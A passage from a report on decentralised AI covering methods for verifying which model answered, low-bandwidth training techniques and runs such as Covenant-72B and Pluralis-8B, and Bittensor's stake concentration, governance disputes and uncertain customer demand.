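| Trusted hardware | 3 to 15 per cent less output, in one test of a small model | Before sending the question | The manufacturer, and that nobody has broken into the chip |
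| Optimistic scheme | Little, apart from the work of those who rerun answers | After the dispute period | That at least one honest participant is checking |
| Activation fingerprint | Little for the provider; the checker may have to run the model once | Soon after the answer | The checker, and that nobody can imitate the fingerprint |
| Privacy-based check | Little beyond the private calculation, which is itself expensive | With the answer or soon after | That the provider cannot read the request |

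For most customers of a closed model, trusted hardware looks like the best of these options in the near term, if it can be extended to the largest models. Proofs make more sense where a customer has reason to distrust the chip, for example because a hostile government owns the data centre.

### Who could use these checks

None of these methods requires a decentralised network. Anthropic, which controls its models centrally, released FlashProve, the most capable proof system described here. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that FlashProve belongs to the same family of proofs as those used by Starknet, a blockchain network. Blockchain developers have helped to build tools that a large AI company could use to make its service easier to check.

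The choice of method depends more on whether the weights are open than on whether the system is decentralised. Optimistic schemes and TOPLOC need someone outside the provider to hold the weights, so they suit a network that shares them. They would work equally well for companies hosting Llama, including those that failed the audit in 2024. The developer of a closed model would have to share its weights with a checker it trusted, or use trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs.

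Decentralised networks may have a stronger reason to adopt such checks, because strangers supply their answers. A network can also refuse to pay for any answer without evidence of which model produced it, whereas a large company's customers have to persuade the company to provide that evidence. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reported in November that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory planned to deploy FlashProve.

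Anthropic suggests that regulators might use such proofs to confirm that a company serves only approved models, or that it is using its chips to answer questions rather than to train a more powerful model. However, proof that a company used some chips to answer questions does not rule out training on others.

Customers of a closed model also need to know which model the fingerprint belongs to. A developer could publish a weak model's fingerprint under a strong model's name, and every proof would still pass. Independent evaluators could prevent this by demanding proofs while they test a model and publishing its fingerprint with their results, so that customers could confirm they were using the same model. The check would also reveal honest switching, such as when Claude Fable 5's safeguards pass requests to Claude Opus 4.8, because the reply would match a different fingerprint.

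A fingerprint identifies a set of weights but doesn't show how they were produced. The novelist who asked whether a model was trained on her book could learn for certain which model had reproduced a passage from it, and that might help her in court. To learn what the developer trained it on, she would need a record of the training that produced those weights. *Training Witnesses* proposes a record of this kind, but the developer would probably compress or convert the model before serving it, which changes the fingerprint. Someone would then also have to prove that the served weights were derived from the ones in the record.

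## Whether decentralised training can reach the scale of leading models

Inspecting every step of a decentralised training run would tell outsiders little about how the strongest models are made unless such runs can produce models of that strength. For years the main obstacle was slow connections between participants. Researchers have found several ways to train despite them, and gathering enough computing power now looks like the harder problem.

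### Why slow connections matter

In the simplest form of shared training, each participant holds a full copy of the model, calculates an update from its own data and sends it to the others before anyone takes the next step. The update contains one number for each parameter. At two bytes per number, an update for a model with 72 billion parameters is 144 gigabytes, or 1,152 gigabits. Sending it once over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. Compressing the update 100-fold cuts this to about 12 seconds.

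Most homes have slower connections. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts typical upload speeds at about 60 megabits per second in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, the uncompressed update would take more than five hours. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, requires about 235,000 updates, and Epoch AI calculates that exchanging them this way would take 5,000 years.

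Chips in the same data-centre machine can exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and a training step there may take less than a second. Even a 12-second wait after every step would be far too long, so besides using compression, participants have to communicate less often or send something smaller than the whole model.

### Ways to communicate less

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each participant take many training steps alone before the group compares results. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give a version of the rule for combining them:

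$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(\theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}\big)$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, $\theta_r^{(t,H)}$ is participant $r$'s copy after $H$ steps of training on its own, $R$ is the number of participants, and $\alpha$ sets how far the shared model moves. Suppose one parameter starts at 10 and three participants end the round with 9.4, 9.1 and 9.7. They have moved it down by 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, an average of 0.6. If $\alpha$ is 1, the next round starts from 9.4.

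The DiLoCo paper reports that participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. But the loss grows with the number of participants, because their copies of the model diverge. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a centralised run of the same quality.

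Participants can also compress the updates they send. In the Covenant-72B run, they divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Participants stored most of what they left out and added it to their next update, so a small change that kept recurring was eventually sent.

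DisTrO, from the American company Nous Research, borrows an idea from the JPEG image format, which describes a picture as a sum of waves and leaves out those that contribute little. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that DisTrO does the same to the running average of a participant's recent updates and sends only the strongest waves. The company later found that it could send just the sign of each wave, plus or minus, which shrank the messages by a further factor of more than three. Participants also start the next step while the results of the last one are still in transit.

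All these methods still require each participant to have enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research avoids this by splitting the model into stages. A machine runs a few of the model's layers and passes its results to a machine that holds the next few. Error signals then travel back through the machines so that each can adjust its own layers.

These intermediate results are also large. For a text of 4,096 tokens, a model that uses 5,120 numbers per token has to pass on about 671 megabits at every boundary between stages, which takes over three seconds at 200 megabits per second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis made these messages 100 times smaller by designing the model so that all its layers write their results within the same small set of directions. Similarly, it takes three numbers to locate a cup in a room, but only two if the cup is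 on a table whose position everyone knows. The receiver can reconstruct the results exactly, but the restriction leaves the model with about 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted model of the same shape.

Several machines hold copies of each stage, and these copies also drift apart. Every 20 steps, the machines average a random 5 per cent of their parameters while training continues. An exchange can last as long as five steps, so each machine adds the result as a correction to its current value. For example, if a parameter was 3.0 when the exchange began, the average was 3.2 and the machine has since reached 3.1, the machine adds 0.2 to get 3.3. Replacing the value with 3.2 would erase what the machine had learned during the exchange.

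Splitting a model across machines suits large models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data the machines send each other but quadruples the computation, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

### The runs of 2024 and 2025

These are four of the main runs that have used such methods to pre-train a model:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
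| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 at once, with eight H100 chips each | Approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion, of 20 trillion planned | Providers of data-centre-class computing | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 in total, most with eight B200 chips | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines in total, about 60 at once, mostly with consumer chips | Anyone with the hardware, when a place was free |

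The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo and simple compression. Participants alternated between about 38 minutes of training and about eight minutes of exchanging results, so their chips were busy roughly 82 per cent of the time. Epoch AI rates the model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from the same period that took a similar amount of computation. Decentralised training therefore seems to have reduced performance only modestly, although both models were weak.

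In December 2024, Nous Research tested its method by training a model with 15 billion parameters for 11,000 steps, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It then began training Consilience on Psyche, a network that uses the Solana blockchain to coordinate the work. The checkpoint from Consilience's first run had been trained on only about 6 per cent of the planned text. Lidin and colleagues found that it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, where guessing would give 25 per cent. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research celebrates the run's size but says it is now moving "from provability to performance". Its next steps included small experiments to improve its training recipe and post-training another company's model.

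That model came from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and had 36 billion parameters. Nous Research post-trained it twice, once on 24 Psyche machines in data centres linked by the internet and once in the usual centralised way. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests and that communication did not slow the training. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison for a finished product, but the two runs also used different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model to reduce its errors, so the better scores may have nothing to do with decentralisation.

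Prime Intellect had also turned to post-training. In April 2025, *Import AI 409* (Clark, 2025) reported that the company had begun INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. It started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and improved it by reinforcement learning. This method mostly involves generating answers for the model to learn from, which machines can do separately, using a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. More than 800 machines contributed, and generating answers took about four times as much computation as the training itself. Prime Intellect let people help generate answers without prior approval.

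Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They say it is unclear whether decentralisation or a wider problem with reinforcement learning was the cause.

Prime Intellect used a centralised setup for INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training run. Epoch AI reports the change but doesn't explain it. A plausible reason is that a company that can rent a suitable cluster avoids the engineering work and losses of training over the internet. Epoch AI expects the largest developers to keep using data centres for much the same reason.

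### Covenant-72B

The largest of the four pre-training runs finished in March 2026. Covenant AI ran it on Templar, the Bittensor subnet described earlier, and the network's Gauntlet scores determined whose updates were used. Participants did not need prior approval, but they each needed at least eight B200 chips, which excluded almost all private individuals. In an average round, the network used updates from about 17 participants, with a maximum of 20.

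Participation was lower than the training schedule assumed, so the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run to reach its target amount of training text. An open network has to adjust as participation changes, while a company with its own cluster can plan around a fixed number of chips.

Lidin and colleagues tested the finished model against earlier decentralised models and centrally trained ones, using the same procedure for all of them:

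| Model | Training | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Decentralised | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% | 44.8% |
| Consilience (40B) | Decentralised | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% | 31.1% |
| Covenant-72B | Decentralised | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% | 56.8% |
| K2 (65B) | Centralised | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Centralised | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% | 57.4% |

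HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as the two centralised models of similar size, despite being trained on less text. This is strong evidence that strangers can train a model of this size together without ruining it. It is weaker evidence that decentralised training is competitive, since Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. The comparison also mixes the effects of decentralisation with those of different data. Covenant-72B finished its pre-training on higher-quality text, about a quarter of it instructions and responses, which may have helped it on exams.

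The reported speed is impressive but hard to reconcile with the stated limit on download speeds. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues say this assumes that no participant's connection downloads faster than 500 megabits per second. Even after 146-fold compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes. The real connections may have been faster, or the limit may have applied to each of several machines at a site.

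Covenant AI then turned the model into a chat assistant outside the network. The assistant followed instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and Llama 2 70B and did better on competition mathematics. On school mathematics problems, it scored 63.9 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent for K2.

BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) described a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the same subnet. With the same compression, each update would be about 14 times as large as Covenant-72B's.

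### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis set out to show that much smaller machines could contribute. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, it let people join with a consumer graphics card or one comparable data-centre model. Each participant needed at least 24 gigabytes of memory on the card, 80 gigabytes in the computer and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. A home computer that meets these requirements is powerful, but it costs far less than eight B200 chips.

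Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses, more than it could accept, and admitted 208 of them at least once, typically after a wait of about six hours. Contributors came and went throughout the 40 days. When a large group left at once, the model's error rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

For each unit of rated computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a standard centralised run on H100 chips. The model's error was slightly higher than that of a centralised reference run, which Pluralis stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Because both runs used the same compressed design, the comparison shows that unreliable machines and connections did little harm, but not how much harm the compression did. Avraham and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the system, not to build a competitive model.

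Pluralis kept control of parts of the run. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which supplied about 30 per cent of the network's computing power, and kept four more machines on each of the five middle stages. It also ran the service that admitted contributors and assigned them to stages.

Splitting a model among contributors can make it less transparent. Each contributor holds only one stage, and Pluralis wants future versions to prevent anyone from extracting the complete weights, so that the model's value stays with the people who trained it. Outsiders could not then download and examine the model, as they can with open weights. In the 2026 run, Pluralis's own machines together held every stage, so contributors were limited to part of the model but the company was not.

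### How far behind the largest models

A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. By this rule, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Marin's centrally trained model took about five times as many, counting only the parameters active for each token. Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, about 1,000 times as many as for Covenant-72B.

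In December 2025, while Covenant-72B was still in training, Epoch AI estimated how far decentralised training could grow and concluded that slow connections would probably not limit it. If participants started from INTELLECT-1's methods, but halved the number of bits per value and sent only a quarter of the values, they could exchange updates for a model eight times as large in the same time. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, so this would allow 64 times as much computation. Exchanging updates during training instead of between rounds could allow another fourfold increase.

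Together, these improvements would permit a run about 250 times the size of INTELLECT-1, but still only about one-thirtieth the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI's optimism about reaching the frontier therefore depends on further methods, such as splitting the model. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of the techniques have not been tested at scale or in combination, and that some will fail.

Computing power is the tighter limit. The largest active network Epoch AI found was Templar, at about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. The largest data centres could perform about 300 times as many. But the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

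To judge whether such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network that powerful could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, in 100 days. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would buy a data centre large enough to train a frontier model.

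These comparisons suggest that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 with something like volunteering, or 3,000 with investment on Bitcoin's scale. Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, so somebody would have to buy new ones. Epoch AI thinks the rapid growth could continue for three to six years but does not expect decentralised runs to catch up with leading models this decade.

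The 2026 runs described here fell behind even that trend. Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs of 2025 used up to about 6 × 10²³ operations, so 20-fold growth would mean a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used slightly fewer operations than the 2025 figure, and Pluralis-8B used only about 3 × 10²². Two runs are too few to establish a slowdown, particularly as Pluralis deliberately chose small machines, but they do not support the expectation that decentralised training will catch up quickly.

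### Many sites with one owner

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers how one company might train a model across many sites, although its finding can sound like support for decentralised AI. The training would use 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than any one site could easily obtain. The article describes 23 data centres near American gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Together, they could train a model with about 100 times the computation of Grok 4 in roughly 100 days.

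Each connection between the sites would carry 6 million gigabits per second, about 100 million times as much as a typical home internet upload, and the sites could exchange a full update in less than a quarter of a second. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

This arrangement spreads out the machines but leaves control with one company. Kryś and colleagues note that developers had already used several data centres for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. If large companies can get around electricity shortages this way, they will find it easier to stay ahead of decentralised networks.

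### Whether the gap matters

Advocates have argued for years that paying contributors will attract far more computing power than any company owns. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, written for Pluralis, Long (2024) accepts that volunteers are not enough but points to Bitcoin mining, which used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use about 0.24 gigawatts. Long also expects contributors to save money by using cheap local electricity and avoiding the cost of cooling a data centre.

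A great deal of AI hardware exists outside the largest sites. In late 2025, the biggest data centre held less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The queue to join Pluralis-8B shows that some owners are willing to contribute, but it numbered only in the hundreds, while frontier runs use the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips. Bitcoin miners buy equipment because they can sell the coins they earn. A training network would have to offer rewards of similar value, but Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the field's leading start-ups had raised only about $145 million in total.

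Leading AI development has also grown in scale since Long made the comparison. One data centre under construction in Wyoming is designed to grow to 10 gigawatts, more than half the power that all Bitcoin miners used in 2022. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can quickly adopt any training method that works well for a decentralised network, so better algorithms alone will not let decentralised networks catch up.

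Perhaps a network does not need to match the strongest models. Long points out that smaller ones are useful for specialised jobs such as enlarging images or imitating a particular voice, and a network could grow by training these first. Epoch AI expects decentralised projects to produce larger open models that trail the frontier, helped by better chips and more efficient training. Aiming below the frontier is more realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with Long's argument that users move to the best general model and leave little for the rest. If that is right, a network that stays behind will struggle to earn enough to pay its contributors.

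Post-training could help decentralised projects catch up, since machines can generate answers with little communication. Kryś and colleagues consider it particularly suitable for decentralised networks. But it also requires skilled people and the kind of public tasks that Marin's developers found scarce, and adding graphics cards would not fix a shortage of either.

A network can avoid pre-training by starting from a company's open-weight model, as was done for INTELLECT-2 and Hermes 4.3, but most of the model's history then remains hidden. Someone who followed every step of Hermes 4.3's training on Psyche would still not know what went into ByteDance's earlier training of the model.

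## Whether decentralised networks are open and used in practice

The advocates' objection to central control applies equally to a network that a few people control. Bittensor, the network with the best public evidence, is more open about money than most companies but much less decentralised than its supporters have claimed.

### How many projects are fully decentralised

Lui and colleagues rate 48 projects in their survey and give only seven of them full marks for decentralisation. About 38 get a lower mark because they have some centralised parts or some parts that run outside the blockchain. Six of the seven handle only data; Filecoin, for example, rents out storage. The seventh, OpenLedger, also covers training and inference. Bittensor and FLock get the lower mark.

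A project could get the lower mark because it keeps large files off the blockchain to save money, or because one company runs the server on which everything depends. The count of 38 is therefore a poor guide to how many projects a single organisation controls. Checking for such control requires looking closely at one network, and Bittensor was the largest by market value in 2025.

### Who holds the stake in Bittensor

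Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed about 6.7 million daily records of stake and rewards from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. The records cover 121,567 wallets (accounts that hold tokens) in all 64 subnets. Both researchers work at FLock, a competitor of Bittensor, but they could do the analysis because Bittensor's ledger is public. Few companies give outsiders such detailed records of who earns what.

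The table gives figures for the median subnet:

| | Stake, all wallets | Stake, validators only | Rewards, all wallets | Rewards, validators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share held by the top 1% of wallets | 90% | 66% | 24% | 69% |
| Concentration index | 0.089 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Number of equal holders with the same index | 11 | 17 | 20 | 15 |

Among validators alone, the top 1 per cent held about two thirds of the stake. This is more useful than the 90 per cent figure for all wallets, because most wallets belong to miners and only validators' stake gives weight to the scores that decide rewards.

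The concentration index is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It adds up the squares of everyone's shares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

If ten holders each have a tenth of the stake, each squared share is 0.01 and the index is 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders who would produce the same result, so stake in the median subnet was about as concentrated as if 11 wallets had shared it equally. A checking system with hundreds of members is weak if about six of them can outvote the rest, even though a market with 11 similar firms offers buyers a real choice and American regulators would call it unconcentrated.

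Under Yuma consensus, validators who together hold more than half of a subnet's stake can largely decide which miners get paid. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets together held that much. One person can own several wallets, so the number of independent decision-makers may be even smaller.

Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets. However, the concentration index stopped falling near 0.08 once subnets were about six months old, which is equivalent to 12 or 13 holders with equal stakes. Time alone therefore seems unlikely to spread the stake widely.

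Lui and Sun also asked whether the network rewards good work. For miners, the correlation between stake and reward was about 0.5 to 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), while the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.1 to 0.3. They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. This is less clear for miners, because the reward formula in the paper's appendix does not include a miner's stake. Stake and reward may be correlated because miners who earn more end up with more tokens. The performance score is also based on validators' opinions, so it does not directly measure the quality of miners' models.

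The researchers' main remedy is to cap the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. A large holder could get around the cap by dividing their tokens among many wallets. Data markets face the same problem of false names.

These figures end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor introduced a major reform called "dynamic TAO". Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how much of the network's newly issued currency each subnet received. Under the reform, each subnet's share depends on how people buy and sell that subnet's own token. Lui and Sun expected this to change how concentrated the network was, but left measuring the effects to later research.

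### Who can change the rules

According to Bittensor's *Governance* page, protocol changes go through an account controlled by three keys, all of which belong to the Opentensor Foundation, which created the network. The key holders are known as the Triumvirate. The developers have removed an earlier system that let the largest validators vote as a "senate", so holding a lot of stake does not give anyone a vote on the software. The page states that "There is no on-chain voting today."

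A preview of Bittensor's developer documents says that the Foundation kept control to protect the project and make sure it worked, and that handing over power safely takes careful planning. The same document lists blockchain validation, the work of confirming new entries in the ledger, among the powers the Foundation still has to hand over. This weakens the usual argument for a shared ledger, which is that no single organisation can decide what goes into it.

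Bittensor has designed a replacement with two stages. According to Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), it would work as follows:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to consider it. Two of the three members must approve, or the proposal fails.
3. A group of up to 32 reviewers then has between one and two days to object. Sixteen seats go to accounts with the most stake and 16 to the owners of the most valuable subnets.
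4. The change takes effect unless at least 51 per cent of the reviewers vote against it. If 75 per cent vote in favour, it takes effect at once.

With all 32 seats filled, 17 reviewers would have to object within two days to stop a change. This would be a weak check on the Triumvirate, because reviewers who miss the vote in effect consent. Ordinary token holders would have no vote, and half the seats would go to the largest holders, so the concentration of stake would carry over into rule-making.

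The system's launch has slipped. In May 2026, TAO Daily, a news site for Bittensor's supporters, reported in *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* that the system would arrive "this summer". A preview version of Bittensor's *Governance* page described it as live from 24 June. According to the plan published in August, it was not yet in use, and Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*, which runs to October, does not list its release.

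The rules have changed quickly. The same list shows 11 upgrades in July and August 2026. Some fixed faults, but others changed who gets paid and who can own a subnet. In October, another upgrade let each subnet's owner decide once a week how to divide the subnet's rewards and take up to 33 per cent of them. The owner's share had been 18 per cent. Anyone can read about these changes, which is more than most companies offer, but users who dislike one can only complain or leave.

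### The dispute with Covenant AI

The question of who controls Bittensor became public on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI, the company behind the network's best-known model, Covenant-72B, left. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the Triumvirate and making changes whenever he chose. Dare also alleged that Steeves had punished Covenant AI by suspending payments to its subnets, removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing token sales to hurt it.

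Steeves answered the four specific charges the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026):

| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Suspended payments to the subnets | Has no power to do so, but sold some of the subnets' tokens because they were not running |
| Took away moderation powers | Temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, and later restored the ability |
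| Declared the infrastructure obsolete | Did not know what this meant |
| Sold tokens to apply pressure | The sales were small, at less than 1 per cent of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams |

Steeves did not respond to the broader charge about control of the Triumvirate.

Both accounts of the payments could be partly true. Since the 2025 reform, selling a subnet's token reduces the share of new money that the subnet receives. The network's design therefore lets a large investor cut a team's income without any special power, and this influence grows with wealth. Steeves said that the sales affected payments just as anyone else's would.

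The public ledger should help outsiders settle some of this. They can check how many tokens an account sold and when, provided they know who owns it. They can also see which keys approved an upgrade, but not whether the keyholders decided independently. Bittensor's documents support Dare's claim that a small group controls upgrades, but they do not show that Steeves controls the group.

In *The Bittensor Schism*, TAO Daily asks whether Dare was a whistleblower or had carried out a $10 million "rug pull", in which a project's founders sell out and abandon their investors. It estimates that subnets lost about $300 million in value within hours of the announcement. Whatever Dare's motives were, people who had bought the tokens of Covenant AI's subnets depended heavily on one team staying.

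TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* reports that Steeves had already admitted, on stepping down as the Foundation's chief executive, that the blockchain was not fully decentralised and that the Foundation still ran important computers. Steeves argued that Bittensor could not call itself unstoppable while a small group controlled it. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reports that a separate group, Latent 11, took over the network's code in April. That may spread the work of writing upgrades, but the holders of the three keys still approve them.

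The dispute led to one reform. Bittensor now lets people challenge for ownership of a subnet by locking up its tokens for a long time, which earns them a score called conviction. An owner who plans to leave has to unlock tokens first, which is meant to warn everyone else. The May roadmap proposed allowing a takeover at 10 per cent conviction in subnets more than a year old. By August the threshold was 18 per cent, which a challenger has to reach with a single account. The reform makes it harder for an owner to abandon a subnet unnoticed, but it also lets a rich enough challenger buy control.

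### What a user can find out

Someone who sends a question to a model on Bittensor can see from the ledger who staked tokens, how validators scored the miners and how much everyone earned, but not what any model was trained on. Each subnet's owner writes the rules for miners and validators, and those rules operate outside the blockchain. An owner could require miners to publish their data, but the protocol Lui and Sun describe does not. The novelist from earlier sections could therefore find out how much a miner was paid for a model, but not whether the model was trained on her book.

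It is also unclear who would be responsible for harm. Suppose a model on a subnet gives dangerous medical advice. The miner ran the model, the validators scored it highly, the subnet's owner designed the test, and all of them earned tokens. A separate company may have built the app the patient used. According to Bittensor's founding paper, miners can be anonymous and live anywhere, so the patient might never find the miner. A lawyer would probably pursue the app company or the subnet's owner instead, if either could be identified and located, and each could argue that somebody else had produced the answer.

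An article in a student journal at Bowdoin College argues that decentralisation promises to share responsibility but risks leaving no one responsible. By contrast, the writers who sued Anthropic knew whom to sue, and the company had enough money to pay. A decentralised network could reduce the risk by requiring owners to identify themselves and hold insurance, but this would exclude people who join because they can stay anonymous.

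### Whether anyone pays for the service

A high token price is weak evidence that people use a network's models. Bittensor's tokens were worth about $2.12 billion in total in April 2025, but that figure reflects what investors hoped the network would become. Payments to miners are not much better evidence, because Bittensor creates new tokens, called TAO, at regular intervals and divides them among miners, validators and owners. A subnet can therefore pay its miners without having any customers.

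Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* shows how easily investor demand and customer demand can be confused. Yuma, a subsidiary of the cryptocurrency investment company DCG, announced that it had more than $200 million staked on Bittensor, and the article adds that subnets are winning business clients. Investors deposited the $200 million to earn a return, so it is not money that customers spent on AI. An AI assistant drafted the article from Yuma's own announcement, and an editor checked it.

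Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that Score, a computer vision subnet, put its first agent into service at an Avia fuel station, and that Chutes, another subnet, rebuilt its systems so that its main models were overloaded less often. Both reports suggest that somebody is using the services, but a single fuel station is a small start, and the article doesn't give a price or the number of paying customers for either service.

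Lui and colleagues describe decentralised AI as widely adopted in industry. Their table supports only the claim that many companies have built such projects, because it records what each project offers and not who buys it. PYMNTS's *Decentralization Emerges as a Test of Big Tech’s AI Power* describes the business models as untested and adoption as uncertain.

Bittensor has tried to connect payments to demand. Since July 2026 a subnet has had to pass a "demand bar" to earn its full share of new tokens, but the bar depends on market prices, so a subnet popular only with speculators could still pass. A planned upgrade may give better evidence of demand by letting customers buy service credits priced in dollars, which the network would create by destroying some of a subnet's tokens. If those purchases appeared on the public ledger, outsiders could see how much customers were spending and whether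 they came back, though they would still have to rule out owners buying from themselves.

The October 2026 report from the Decentralization Research Center gives a more hopeful picture of alternatives to the large companies. Its first finding is that AI development need not end up controlled by a few. The report relies on interviews with 36 people who build or study such alternatives, and on case studies that three organisations, including the Ethereum Foundation, wrote about their own work. These contributors know the systems well but have reason to present them favourably. The Center also favours decentralisation, and in 2025 it published a paper on how decentralising AI could make it fairer, safer and more transparent.

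The report describes working systems, which shows that the alternatives are more than proposals, but a system can work without having many users. The Center's definition of an alternative also extends well beyond blockchain networks to include institutions and technical standards, so the report provides little evidence about demand for networks like Bittensor.

### Why customers and miners hesitate

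Checking strangers' work makes a network's answers slower or more expensive. Lui and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs take longer as models grow, while optimistic schemes are faster but require more assumptions about who is monitoring the work. A company that trusts its own staff and machines can skip most of these checks. A network therefore has to make up for the difference with something customers value, such as cheaper computing or independence from one supplier.

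Privacy is a further obstacle for hospitals, banks and law firms. Lui and colleagues argue that decentralised training can help, because the data can stay with its owner. But when someone queries a trained model, a participant's computer has to process the question. If strangers share a chip, traces of one customer's data can stay in memory where the next customer could find them. A cloud company can inspect the low-level software on its machines, but a participant in an open network might run an old version with known weaknesses. A hospital that must account for everyone who handles a patient's record would struggle to approve the use of such a network.

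Miners usually earn tokens but pay their bills in ordinary money, so a fall in the token's price can turn their profit into a loss. On the day Covenant AI left, TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours. A miner who earned one TAO and spent $300 on electricity and equipment each day would have gone from a daily profit of $38 to a loss of $15. The price soon fell further, to about $262, more than 65 per cent below its peak of April 2024. If miners switch off their machines when the price drops, customers lose service for reasons unrelated to the quality of the models.

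Networks also differ in how they pay for growth. Akash, which rents out computing power, began by creating new tokens at a rate of 100 per cent a year and halves that rate every two years. At the initial rate, the supply doubles in a year, which halves the share of anyone who holds tokens without earning more. The new tokens attract suppliers early on. IO.NET, a competitor, reduces its rewards every month after the first year. Lui and colleagues list the effects of these policies as an open question, so it is hard for a supplier to judge whether an expensive chip will earn back its price.

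### Public records and hidden computers

Decentralised training could make records easier for the public to read, but it could also make the computers harder for a government to find or switch off. Kryś and colleagues describe the second effect in detail. Many proposals for regulating AI assume that the most powerful models come from a few huge data centres, which are easy to see and belong to known companies. That assumption becomes less reliable if these models can be trained on scattered machines with slow connections.

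A developer could hide the size of a training run by splitting it among cloud companies. If a law applied to runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, a developer could rent computers from 11 companies and have each perform 10²⁴. The total would exceed the limit, but each company would see only a job well below it. Methods such as DiLoCo make this more practical because the sites rarely need to exchange results, and Kryś and colleagues think a developer could delay the exchanges to make their pattern harder to recognise.

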